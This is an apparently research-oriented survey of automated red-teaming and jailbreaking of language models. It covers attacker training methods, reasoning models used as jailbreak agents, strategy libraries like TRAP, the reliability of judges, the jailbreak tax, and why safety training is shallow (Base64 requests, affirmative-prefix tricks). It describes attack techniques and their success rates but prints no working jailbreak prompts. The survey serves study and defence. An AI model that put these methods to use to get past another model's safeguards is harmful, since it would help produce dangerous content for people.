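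Researchers can use a public model to predict which part of a prompt a secret model will probably react to. A fuzzer that used these predictions reached a 90% success rate with over 70% fewer queries than earlier methods. Limited to 25 queries per request, it succeeded on 84% of requests with GPT-4o and 94% with GPT-3.5, both older models. The similarity in how models react to prompts may also help explain why jailbreaks transfer between them.

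### Why a successful attacker repeats itself

The "invisible" questions were a predictable result of the way Perez and colleagues trained their attacker. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the usual objective in this form:

maximise E[R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

E is an average over the prompts the attacker writes and the replies it gets, and R(y) is the judge's score for a reply y. The second term penalises the attacker, π, for moving away from an ordinary language model, π_ref. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the size of the penalty.

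The reward R(y) doesn't depend on whether the attacker has used a prompt before. Suppose one prompt succeeds 95% of the time and a thousand others succeed 90% of the time. An attacker that always writes the first prompt succeeds 95% of the time, while one that uses them all equally succeeds about 90% of the time. Training on success alone favors the first attacker, although the second is far more useful to a developer. In practice, the attacker may never find most of the thousand other prompts, because training reinforces whatever works early on.

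A larger penalty β keeps the prompts more varied by holding the attacker close to an ordinary language model. Ordinary language models are usually bad at red teaming, so the success rate falls. Hong and colleagues wanted to reward variety itself, which requires a way to measure it.

One common measure, Self-BLEU, counts how many short sequences of words a prompt shares with the other prompts in a set, so a high score means a lot of repetition. It depends entirely on wording, so "How do I bake bread?" and "What's a good recipe for a loaf?" would score as quite different. The other common measure uses an embedding model, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity, and the two questions about bread would score as similar.

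Hong and colleagues used both measures. Their attacker earned a higher reward for a prompt unlike any it had written earlier in training, and a lower one each time it repeated a prompt. They called this curiosity, after a technique that rewards robots and game-playing programs for reaching unfamiliar situations. They also added a small reward for randomness in word choice.

In the first experiment, the attacker and the target were both small versions of GPT-2. The attacker added a few words to the opening of a film review, and the target continued it. The curious attacker got toxic continuations about as often as one trained on success alone, and its prompts were much more varied by both measures. Against models that follow instructions, its prompts were both more varied and more successful. Searching for novelty apparently led it to effective prompts that the other attacker never produced.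 The curious attacker also got toxic replies from a version of LLaMA 2 with extensive RLHF training.

An earlier method, tested for comparison, rewarded variety in the target's replies instead of in the prompts. It didn't produce varied prompts, because an attacker can get different replies by reusing prompts.

### A separate place for each kind of attack

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) finds varied prompts without scoring them for variety. It uses a method called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution of each type instead of the best solution overall. The prompts are stored in a grid. In the safety version, one axis lists categories of harm and the other lists styles of attack, and each cell holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination.

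*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, describes each round. The program takes a prompt from one cell and chooses a second cell, at random or by some other rule. A language model rewrites the prompt to suit the second cell, and the new prompt replaces the one already there if it does better. A prompt about fraud, however successful, can't replace the one in the weapons cell, but a rewritten version might, because a prompt that works for one type of harm often needs only small changes to work for another.

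The method also found hundreds of effective prompts each in question answering and cybersecurity. A developer can see from the grid which combinations remain empty. But the researchers choose the rows and columns, so Gaikwad's objection to fixed lists of harms applies here too.

### OpenAI's separation of goals from attacks

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits the search for jailbreaks into two steps. The first uses an ordinary language model to generate thousands of goals an attacker might have, each with a yes-or-no question for judging success. An ordinary model is good at proposing many different goals but bad at achieving them, so the second step uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to achieve whichever goal it is given.

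This wasn't enough, because the attacker applied the same few tricks to every goal. They next had it make a series of attempts at each goal and rewarded each new attempt according to

1 − (its similarity to the most similar earlier attempt).

Two prompts that use the same trick for different goals have different embeddings, so an ordinary similarity score makes them look more varied than they are. Beutel and colleagues removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal and compared what was left, which they treated as the style of the attack. They also penalised long prompts, because the attacker could otherwise increase its variety score by adding irrelevant text.

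The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5. In the table, higher variety figures mean the prompts were less alike.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained on success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
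| Separate goals, series of attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, rewarded for variety of style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

At the extremes of the trade-off, the untrained attacker wrote very different prompts that almost never worked, and the attacker trained on success alone wrote nearly the same prompt every time. The last three attackers traded some success for considerably more variety. Results varied a lot between training runs, especially for the curiosity reward, so small differences in the table don't mean much.

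The success rates in the table come from OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flags unsafe content of any kind. The results were less impressive when Beutel and colleagues checked whether the attacker had achieved its specific goal. The attacker with separate goals and single attempts succeeded 15% of the time, and both attackers that made a series of attempts succeeded 3% of the time. The reward for these two attackers combined both tests, but they mostly learned to satisfy the moderation classifier and ignore the goal. The thousands of different goals therefore influenced the jailbreaks much less than the researchers intended.

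The method worked better for prompt injection, where the question attached to each goal was the only test of success. Trained attackers succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, compared with 2% for an untrained attacker, and their prompts were nearly as varied overall as the untrained attacker's.

Beutel and colleagues say that researchers have no agreed measure of variety. In their own results, the curiosity attacker's prompts scored reasonably well for variety but looked fairly uniform to a person reading them. An attacker trained to increase a variety score will exploit the weaknesses of that score, just as it exploits a judge's mistakes.

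### Reasoning models as attackers

The attackers described so far either receive special training or belong to a program that manages the search. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver asked whether an ordinary commercial model could find jailbreaks by itself. They gave written instructions to four reasoning models, which write a plan hidden from the target before replying, and had each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models. Unlike the target in PAIR, these targets saw the whole conversation, so an attacker could begin harmlessly and lead up to the request.

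The researchers used 70 harmful requests in seven categories. Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow. On a sample of 100 replies, the models' scores agreed closely with the researchers' own. The researchers couldn't verify that all the instructions would work.

The paper's most quoted figure, a success rate of 97.14%, means that 68 of the 70 requests drew at least one top-scoring reply, not that an attack succeeds 97.14% of the time. Each request was tried in 36 conversations, one for every pairing of attacker and target, which produced 360 replies per request. Even for cybercrime, the category in which top scores were most common, only 7.89% of replies received one.

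The results for individual targets are more informative to a developer than the overall figure because they vary widely, although they still combine all four attackers. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply to 90% of the requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B to 71%, GPT-4o to 61%, o4-mini to 34%, Llama 3.1 70B to 33%, and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86% (two of 70).

The attackers differed nearly as much. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring reply from at least one target for 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini for 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71% and Qwen3 235B for 13%. Qwen3 often included its plan in the message to the target, which made the attack easy to recognise, and it sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini tended to stop once they had a harmful answer, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

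The researchers ran two control experiments to test this explanation. In the first, they sent the requests directly to the targets, which rarely gave harmful answers. DeepSeek-V3 did worst, with about 4% of the requests drawing answers that received the top harm score. In the second, they used DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, as the attacker on a random subset of the requests, and only 4 of 900 replies received the top score. They conclude that reasoning ability is essential to the attack.

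This conclusion rests on a single non-reasoning attacker, DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, got an average harm score of 0.55, lower than the 0.885 DeepSeek-V3 got on its subset. So reasoning alone doesn't make a model a good attacker, and some of the difference between DeepSeek-V3 and the better attackers could come from other parts of their training.

The attackers were autonomous in the sense that nobody intervened once a conversation had started, but their instructions included suggested strategies and advice on handling refusals. The researchers had improved these instructions through extensive testing. An attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak the target didn't appear able to succeed, and the attackers mostly used the suggested strategies. The researchers say that reasoning models put jailbreaking within reach of non-experts, which seems right for a non-expert who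 has good instructions. They didn't publish their own instructions.

Hagendorff and colleagues also warn of "alignment regression", in which more capable models become better at undermining other models' safety training. The concern is plausible, but they tested four attackers from different companies at one point in time, and showing a trend would require testing several generations of models.

### Ordinary optimisers and libraries of known attacks

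Software developers use programs called prompt optimisers to improve prompts automatically. Given a task, such as answering customers' questions, and a way to score the answers, an optimiser tries new wordings and keeps those that score higher. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual score in three optimisers with GPT-5.1's rating, from 0 to 1, of how dangerous each reply was.

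All three programs increased the average danger rating of all four models in the study. The most effective one raised it from 0.09 to 0.79 for Qwen3 8B, from 0.22 to 0.62 for Llama 4 Maverick, from 0.65 to 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0.05 to 0.35 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These are average ratings, so 0.35 doesn't mean 35% of the attacks succeeded. The largest increase was in Qwen3 8B, a small model with 8 billion weights. Gemini's rating was already high before any optimisation, when its instructions simply told it to answer.

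The programs changed the system prompt but not the user's harmful question. The system prompt contains standing instructions, normally written by an application's developer. People who pay for direct access to a model can write it themselves, but ordinary chatbot users can't. GPT-5.1 both guided the search and graded the results, so part of the increase may reflect wordings that it rates too highly. The researchers checked 25 examples by hand and agreed with its ratings. Restricting access to jailbreak software won't achieve much by itself, because someone can turn a tool for improving prompts into a jailbreak search by changing the score it optimizes.

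*TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, October 2026) describes a search that applies what it learns from one request to the next, whereas PAIR and TAP start over with each request. TRAP has a library of attack strategies, compiled from published jailbreaks and arranged as a tree from general approaches to specific ones. It records which strategies have worked on the current target and uses them more often. Because related strategies share a branch, a success with one also raises the chance of trying its neighbours. TRAP can also reuse wording from earlier successful prompts.

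On the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, with at most ten queries each, TRAP outperformed the other methods on six of seven targets.

| Target | PAIR | TAP | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.8% | 17.3% | 45.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.3% | 13.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 4.2% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7% | 7.3% | 84.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 31.9% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.7% | 25.2% | 97.9% |
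| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PAIR and TAP do far worse in Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh's tests than in the papers that introduced them. Newer models may resist them better, but Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh also used a different judge and kept the original settings instead of adjusting them for each target. The methods also had unequal numbers of queries. When nine different judges scored a smaller set of replies, no method came first with all of them.

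TRAP's main novelty, the tree, seems to contribute little. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh compared a tree of 36 strategies with an unstructured list of the same 36 on 52 requests. The tree did better on five of the six vulnerable targets, but on four of these its advantage was one request (1.9 percentage points). It succeeded on four more requests than the list against Qwen3-235B and two fewer against Gemini.

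Access to earlier successful prompts made a larger difference on some targets. It raised the success rate on GPT-4o mini from 23.1% to 61.5%, although the search did slightly better without it on Gemini and DeepSeek. Even without earlier prompts, the full library of strategies succeeded on more than 60% of requests with five of the seven targets. Much of TRAP's success seems to come from knowledge that people and other programs had already collected. Its results are therefore better evidence that known kinds of attack still work on these models than that automated search finds new ones.

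The choice of targets also limits how well the results apply to current systems. Mistral-7B has only 7 billion weights, GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a cheaper version of a model line that Google has since replaced. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B are larger, but the study includes none of the flagship models of late 2026. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights are public, isn't new either, and none of the five methods in the study succeeded against it.

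## How can one tell that a jailbreak has succeeded?

An automated search produces far more responses than anyone can read. Most published success rates therefore come from automated judges, which make enough mistakes to change which attack looks strongest or which model looks safest. The people who build judges also disagree about what counts as a success.

### What counts as a success

Suppose a model agrees to write malicious software, but the code it writes doesn't run. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) counts this as a successful attack because the model clearly tried to comply. Its test is meant to measure safety training separately from programming skill. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) is meant to measure how much a response would help an attacker, so useless code should get a low score. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) counts an attack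 as successful only if the response completely answers the original request.

A developer checking whether a model has learned to refuse may prefer the first definition, while someone estimating the danger to the public may prefer one of the others. The success rate under one definition is a poor guide to the rate under another.

Researchers use four main kinds of judge: lists of refusal phrases, human raters, classifiers trained for the task, and general language models given written instructions. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six automated judges with the majority vote of three experts on 200 responses to jailbreak prompts and 100 responses to harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

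| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard (classifier) | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 (classifier) | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 with instructions | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B with instructions | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

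### Searching for refusal phrases

The simplest judge searches a response for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and reports a success if it finds none. It is fast and gives the same verdict every time, but it also counts nonsense, evasion and changes of subject as successes. Its 64.2% error rate on harmless responses in the table probably overstates the problem, because many of those responses were proper answers to harmless questions and so contained no refusal.

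Souly and colleagues also found a large error on real attacks. They compared several judges with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, and the refusal-phrase judge scored responses 0.484 too high on average. Its ranking of 17 jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking (1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse), so it tended to rank jailbreaks higher when people rated them as less effective.

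Souly and colleagues also tried to reproduce the 43% success rate that Yong and colleagues had reported against GPT-4 just by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. The published example showed the start of a reply that appeared to give bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues read complete replies, they found mostly empty or incoherent text and no usable information about explosives.

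Judging by refusal phrases can also understate an attack's success, since a model may apologise and then answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a persuasion-based jailbreak that scored 0% on every model with a refusal-phrase judge and up to 43% on GPT models with a different judge. Mazeika and colleagues also found that changing the number of tokens the target could generate altered the success rate by up to 30%, and earlier papers had no standard for this number.

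### Human raters

Human ratings are the standard for testing other judges, but they are expensive. Souly and colleagues spent their whole $2,500 labelling budget on 1,361 responses, with five people rating each one.

How well raters agree depends partly on what they have to decide. When Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers rated how successful whole conversations were as attacks, they reached a Fleiss's kappa of only 0.32. For *JailMeter*, three people judged only whether a response completely answered the request, and they reached 0.86 on a sample of 100.

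People can make the same mistakes as software. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) asked two people to label 80 harmful responses that had harmless text added around them. They disagreed about five, and in two of these the added text had led one of them to miss the harm.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) told raters to judge whether the model complied, not whether its answer was accurate. Judging compliance takes less technical knowledge, but it means that an invented recipe that would not work still counts as harmful.

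### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labeled responses. Mazeika and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights. They also tested judges on awkward cases, including responses that start with a refusal and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful text that answers a different request. Many judges from earlier papers did poorly on these.

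Their own classifier flagged 26.8% of the harmless responses in Chao and colleagues' test as harmful, and many of these errors were on the harmless questions. Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the harmful responses. Huang and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard is limited by its safety policy, which lists particular categories of risk and can't cover every kind of malicious request.

### Language models with a rubric

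A general language model can also judge a response if it receives the original request and a set of scoring rules, called a rubric. The StrongREJECT rubric asks whether the target refused, how specific its response was and how convincing it was. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a cheerful reply that contains nothing specific or convincing.

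When GPT-4o mini applied the rubric, its average score was only 0.012 above the human average, and its ranking of jailbreaks had a correlation of 0.846 with the human ranking. The HarmBench classifier was almost as good on both measures (0.013 and 0.819). But a judge that is weak in chemistry may give a high score to a response that is convincing but incorrect.

Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B as the judge for JailbreakBench. It was about as accurate as GPT-4, and its public weights meant that no company could change it between tests. The smaller Llama-3-8B often refused to act as a judge. Researchers who submit attacks to the benchmark may not use its judge in their search, which keeps them from fitting the attacks to the judge's mistakes.

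### How often newer studies find judges wrong

Later studies measure a judge's errors by precision, the share of its flags that are correct, and recall, the share of harmful responses that it flags. On 596 responses with human labels, Gao measured a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974 for the HarmBench classifier. Three small general models with a short rubric had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but recall of only 0.65, 0.17 and 0.06. The same responses would therefore give very different success rates depending on the judge.

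Gao recommends trained classifiers over general models, but the comparison gave the classifier an advantage. The responses came from the set that HarmBench's developers used to validate the classifier, and Gao acknowledges that a better rubric might have raised the general models' recall. In the JailbreakBench test, the general models GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B missed less than a tenth of the harmful responses.

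The general models were also much easier to fool than the classifier. Adding harmless text around an unchanged harmful response reversed between 57% and 100% of their correct verdicts, compared with 3.4% of the classifier's. However, a search using the classifier's public weights reversed 21 of 30 correct verdicts.

A jailbreak often makes the target produce a story, computer code or other text that has little to do with the request. JailMeter, published in July 2026, tries to separate the answer from this other text. It divides the response into pieces and extracts those that seem to answer the request. It then checks whether the extract is relevant and concise, revises it if necessary, and judges it instead of the full response.

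To test JailMeter, Huang and colleagues applied 11 jailbreak methods to 60 harmful requests, sent the prompts to GPT-4o mini and discarded the obvious refusals. They labelled 330 of the remaining responses by hand. The table compares JailMeter with four other judges, including one from JailbreakRadar, a 2025 benchmark.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | 29.09% | 23.61% | 98.63% |
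| Refusal phrases plus Llama Guard | 77.88% | 0% | 0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 80.30% | 53.45% | 84.93% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 80.89% | 69.23% | 25.71% |
| JailMeter | 97.27% | 93.24% | 94.52% |

Accuracy alone is a poor guide when one answer is much more common than the other. The combination of refusal phrases and Llama Guard missed every successful jailbreak, yet it was right 77.88% of the time because only about 22% of the responses were successes.

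JailMeter's lead is large, but Huang and colleagues labelled the responses by their own definition of success, and the competing judges follow different definitions. The HarmBench classifier, for example, is meant to flag incomplete attempts, but this test counts those flags as errors. JailMeter also scored 100% on a second test of 100 ordinary answers to harmless instructions, but all of these were successes, so a judge that called everything a success would have scored the same.

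A more capable model doesn't always make a better judge. JailMeter's accuracy fell from 97.27% to 91.21% when Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the larger GPT-4o. When GPT-5.1 applied the StrongREJECT rubric, precision and recall both fell to zero. Huang and colleagues think a stronger model follows a rubric more strictly and so amplifies whatever bias the rubric has.

Schwinn and colleagues reached the most pessimistic conclusion. They collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four public models under several kinds of attack, and found that the average automated judge did only slightly better than chance. However, people labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded the plain refusals that any judge would recognise, so the result applies only to difficult cases.

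### Why rare harm leads to false alarms

A judge can have low error rates and still produce a misleading success rate. Suppose an attack yields 1,000 responses, of which 50 are harmful. The judge correctly flags 90% of the harmful ones (45) and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950 (47.5 on average). The total is 92.5 flags, so the reported success rate is about 9.3% when the true rate is 5%. About half the flags are wrong because harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1.

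Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, as do Schwinn and colleagues. In this example, the precision is 45/92.5, or 48.6%, which gives a corrected rate of 4.5%. The remaining error comes from the five harmful responses that the judge missed.

The correction requires a precision measured on similar responses. If 500 of the 1,000 responses had been harmful, the same judge would have correctly flagged 450 and wrongly flagged 25, for a precision of 94.7%. Correcting the first test with that figure would give 8.8%, which is little better than the uncorrected rate.

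In *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), two classifiers judged the same responses from small public models. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of them and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. When people checked a sample without seeing the verdicts, they agreed with 14% of Granite Guardian's flags and 79% of the HarmBench classifier's. Multiplying each classifier's flag rate by the share of its flags that people agreed with gives about 0.6% and 0.2%, so most of the apparent disagreement about the success rate came from false alarms.

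### How success grows with repeated attempts

Best-of-N, which Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes many random variations of a prompt and counts a success if any of N attempts gets a harmful response. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A model that resists 99.5% of single attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995^200) of failing at least once in 200 attempts.

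The judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts. If the target never gives a harmful response but the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, 200 attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one false success, assuming the mistakes are independent. Schwinn and colleagues allowed the Best-of-N attack up to 10,000 attempts per request and found that it benefited disproportionately from false positives. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request.

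Trying many different jailbreaks also helps an attacker. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on three models, and none averaged more than 0.74 on the StrongREJECT scale. Taking the highest-scoring response to each request from all 37 raised the average to at least 0.95 on every model, though some of that increase could come from selecting responses that the judge had scored too highly.

The 63% figure holds only if all requests are equally difficult. If half the requests instead succeed 1% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 0.5% per attempt, but 200 attempts per request produce at least one success on only about 43% of requests. To predict the effect of many attempts, researchers need to know how the probability of success varies between requests.

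*The Great Pretender* (2026) describes SABER, a method by Feng and colleagues that assumes these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. SABER can estimate success over 1,000 attempts from the results of 100. Feng and colleagues argue that success over N attempts measures risk more faithfully than success on the first.

Biroli's model, published in September 2026, borrows its mathematics from the physics of particles escaping from a trap. A particle needs enough heat to get over a barrier, and a higher barrier makes escape exponentially less likely. The model treats a harmful response as an escape, with probability

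p = e^(−α − η/T),

up to a maximum of 1. The barrier α belongs to the request, and η is a second barrier that changes with each random variation of the prompt. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the target uses when it picks tokens. Five numbers describe how the barriers vary across requests for a given target.

Earlier work reported that Best-of-N follows a power law, in which each doubling of the attempts reduces the share of requests still unanswered by the same factor. Biroli found that the factor changes. In one experiment, doubling a very small number of attempts would have reduced the unanswered share by only about 7%, while doubling several hundred would have reduced it by about three quarters. Biroli also argues that the even faster decline some researchers have reported at the highest numbers of attempts is a side effect of small test sets, where a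 single difficult request eventually determines the result.

Biroli fitted the model to data with up to 100 variations per request and predicted the results for up to 10,000. On two Qwen models, the predicted share of unanswered requests was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 2 for Feng and colleagues' method. This supports the fitted model's description of how success grows, but it didn't reduce the amount of testing, because the fit used 300 responses to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 per request, to predict the outcome of 10,000 attempts.

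The targets had only 3 to 9 billion weights. Most of the experiments added random noise to the embeddings, which requires white-box access, but Biroli found the same structure when changing individual characters in the prompt. The same curve may not describe large commercial models, or attacks like PAIR that learn from earlier failures.

### Why two success rates may not be comparable

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine ways of evaluating attacks in earlier papers. Their benchmark, HarmBench, replaced these with a shared set of 510 harmful requests, a fixed reply length of 512 tokens and a common judging procedure. They ran 18 attack methods on 33 models. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked on all of them. Larger models were no harder to attack than smaller ones in the same family, but vulnerability differed a lot between families, which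 suggests that training matters more than size.

The result depends partly on which requests are tested. Of the 520 requests in AdvBench, 24 ask for bomb-making instructions, so a model that is weak on that topic can fail many times. Other collections include questions that models answer without a jailbreak, or that nobody could answer. StrongREJECT has 313 requests that major models refused and whose answers a person could check. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, so testers can check whether a defence works by refusing everything.

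Changing the judge can change which of two models looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites an experiment in which a rule-based judge gave an attack success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the same attack had success rates of 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

JailbreakBench also records each attack's access to the target model and the number of queries it makes. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded 80% of the time and PAIR 69%, though PAIR again used far fewer queries. A third method, which searched at random for a suffix, succeeded 89% of the time with an average of two queries, compared with PAIR's 34. But those two queries don't include the work of carefully preparing its initial prompt or the earlier search that found its starting suffix. It also used the probabilities the target gave to possible tokens, which PAIR doesn't need.

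### Whether jailbroken answers are any use

A jailbreak can get past a model's refusals but make its answers worse, which researchers call the jailbreak tax. Souly and colleagues tested for this by applying 37 jailbreaks to requests they sent to Dolphin, a model without safety training. Dolphin would have answered anyway, so any change in quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers in Dolphin. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions.

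Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the tax using questions with known answers. They made Llama models refuse harmless maths or biology questions, jailbroke them and marked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on the model's existing safety training and rewrote school maths problems to be about subjects like bombs. As a control, they rewrote the problems again to be about things like unicorns. They defined the tax as

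(normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy,

counting only the questions that the jailbroken model answered.

Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of the school maths problems right. With PAIR, it got only about 8% right, a jailbreak tax (relative loss of accuracy) of 91%. Some of this loss may have been because PAIR's attacker rewrites the question and can change details that matter. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, so making the model refuse maths hadn't damaged its ability to do it. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy was 26%. An attack's success rate didn't predict its tax.

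Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of larger Llama models about as much as that of smaller ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that Anthropic's more capable models clearly lost less accuracy than its weaker ones. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 7.7%. Many of these jailbreaks disguised the question in a code that the weaker models couldn't decode, which may explain why the two studies disagree.

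The loss was greater on questions that required more reasoning, averaging 21.8% across all the models on the set that needed the most and 12.0% on the set that needed the least. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues used the best of ten ways of asking, as a determined attacker might, so a casual user would probably lose more. They advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe. That seems sensible for factual questions, but there is less evidence on longer tasks. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 acting as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%.

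## What do the discovered prompts reveal about safety training?

Some jailbreaks barely reduce a model's accuracy, so safety training must leave intact much of the knowledge needed to answer refused requests. Researchers have proposed several overlapping explanations of why particular prompts bring that knowledge out. Most of the evidence comes from small models with public weights, because testing an explanation usually means examining a model's internals.

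### Conflicting goals and gaps in coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work, one of which it calls competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set the first two goals against the third. For example, one jailbreak tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful, innocent-looking phrase. The model follows this instruction because it is harmless in itself. Refusals rarely come after such a phrase in ordinary text, so the model goes on to answer the harmful request.

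Wei and colleagues called the other cause mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it was never taught to refuse. For example, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 answered harmful requests written in Base64, a standard code that represents data as ordinary characters. Gaikwad's translated requests fit the same explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds that safety training uses relatively little data, so a model can learn the patterns of its training prompts too closely.

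To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues changed one part of a jailbreak at a time. When the jailbreak required GPT-4 to open its answer with only a greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. Another jailbreak had rules against the usual wording of a refusal, and when they reversed those rules, GPT-4 gave no harmful answers. For the coded requests, encoding the request mattered more than having the model reply in code. The jailbreaks therefore depended on the features identified in the theory, not just on being long or strange.

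The researchers also used the two causes to design new jailbreaks, which is a harder test than explaining old ones. Between them, the new jailbreaks succeeded on all 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. Across those requests and 317 others that the researchers hadn't looked at while designing the attacks, the jailbreaks succeeded on more than 96%.

The theory's main weakness is that its categories are too broad. Nearly every successful jailbreak either contains an instruction that conflicts with refusing or takes a form absent from the safety training, so sorting jailbreaks into the two categories afterwards explains little. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two causes a hypothesis and describes the reasons for these failures as "insufficiently understood".

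Wei and colleagues predicted that making models larger wouldn't solve either problem. A larger model with the same training goals has the same conflict between them, and it may understand more kinds of disguised requests. Tests of the jailbreak tax on Anthropic's models fit the second point, since the weaker models couldn't decode some of the disguises.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

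GCG searches only for prompts that make a model begin its reply by agreeing. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that this often works because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which they call shallow safety alignment.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. Qi and colleagues also tested the base version of the model, which has no safety training, by starting each reply with a short refusal and letting the model continue. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the base version of Gemma-7B. Base models have learned from ordinary text that people who refuse to do something don't usually go on to do it. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making a few opening words more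 likely.

To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions on harmful answers, one token at a time. If x is the request and y₍<k₎ is the part of the answer before token k, they measured

KL(π_aligned(· | x, y₍<k₎) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₍<k₎)),

the difference between the two models' probabilities for the next token. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would. When the researchers supplied more and more of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from almost zero to more than half.

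Both stages of fine-tuning give the model little practice at stopping a harmful reply it has already begun. In the first stage, people write sample replies, and they don't normally write ones that begin to give harmful instructions and then stop. In the second, RLHF, the developer scores replies that the model itself produces. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the harmful openings from which it could learn to recover.

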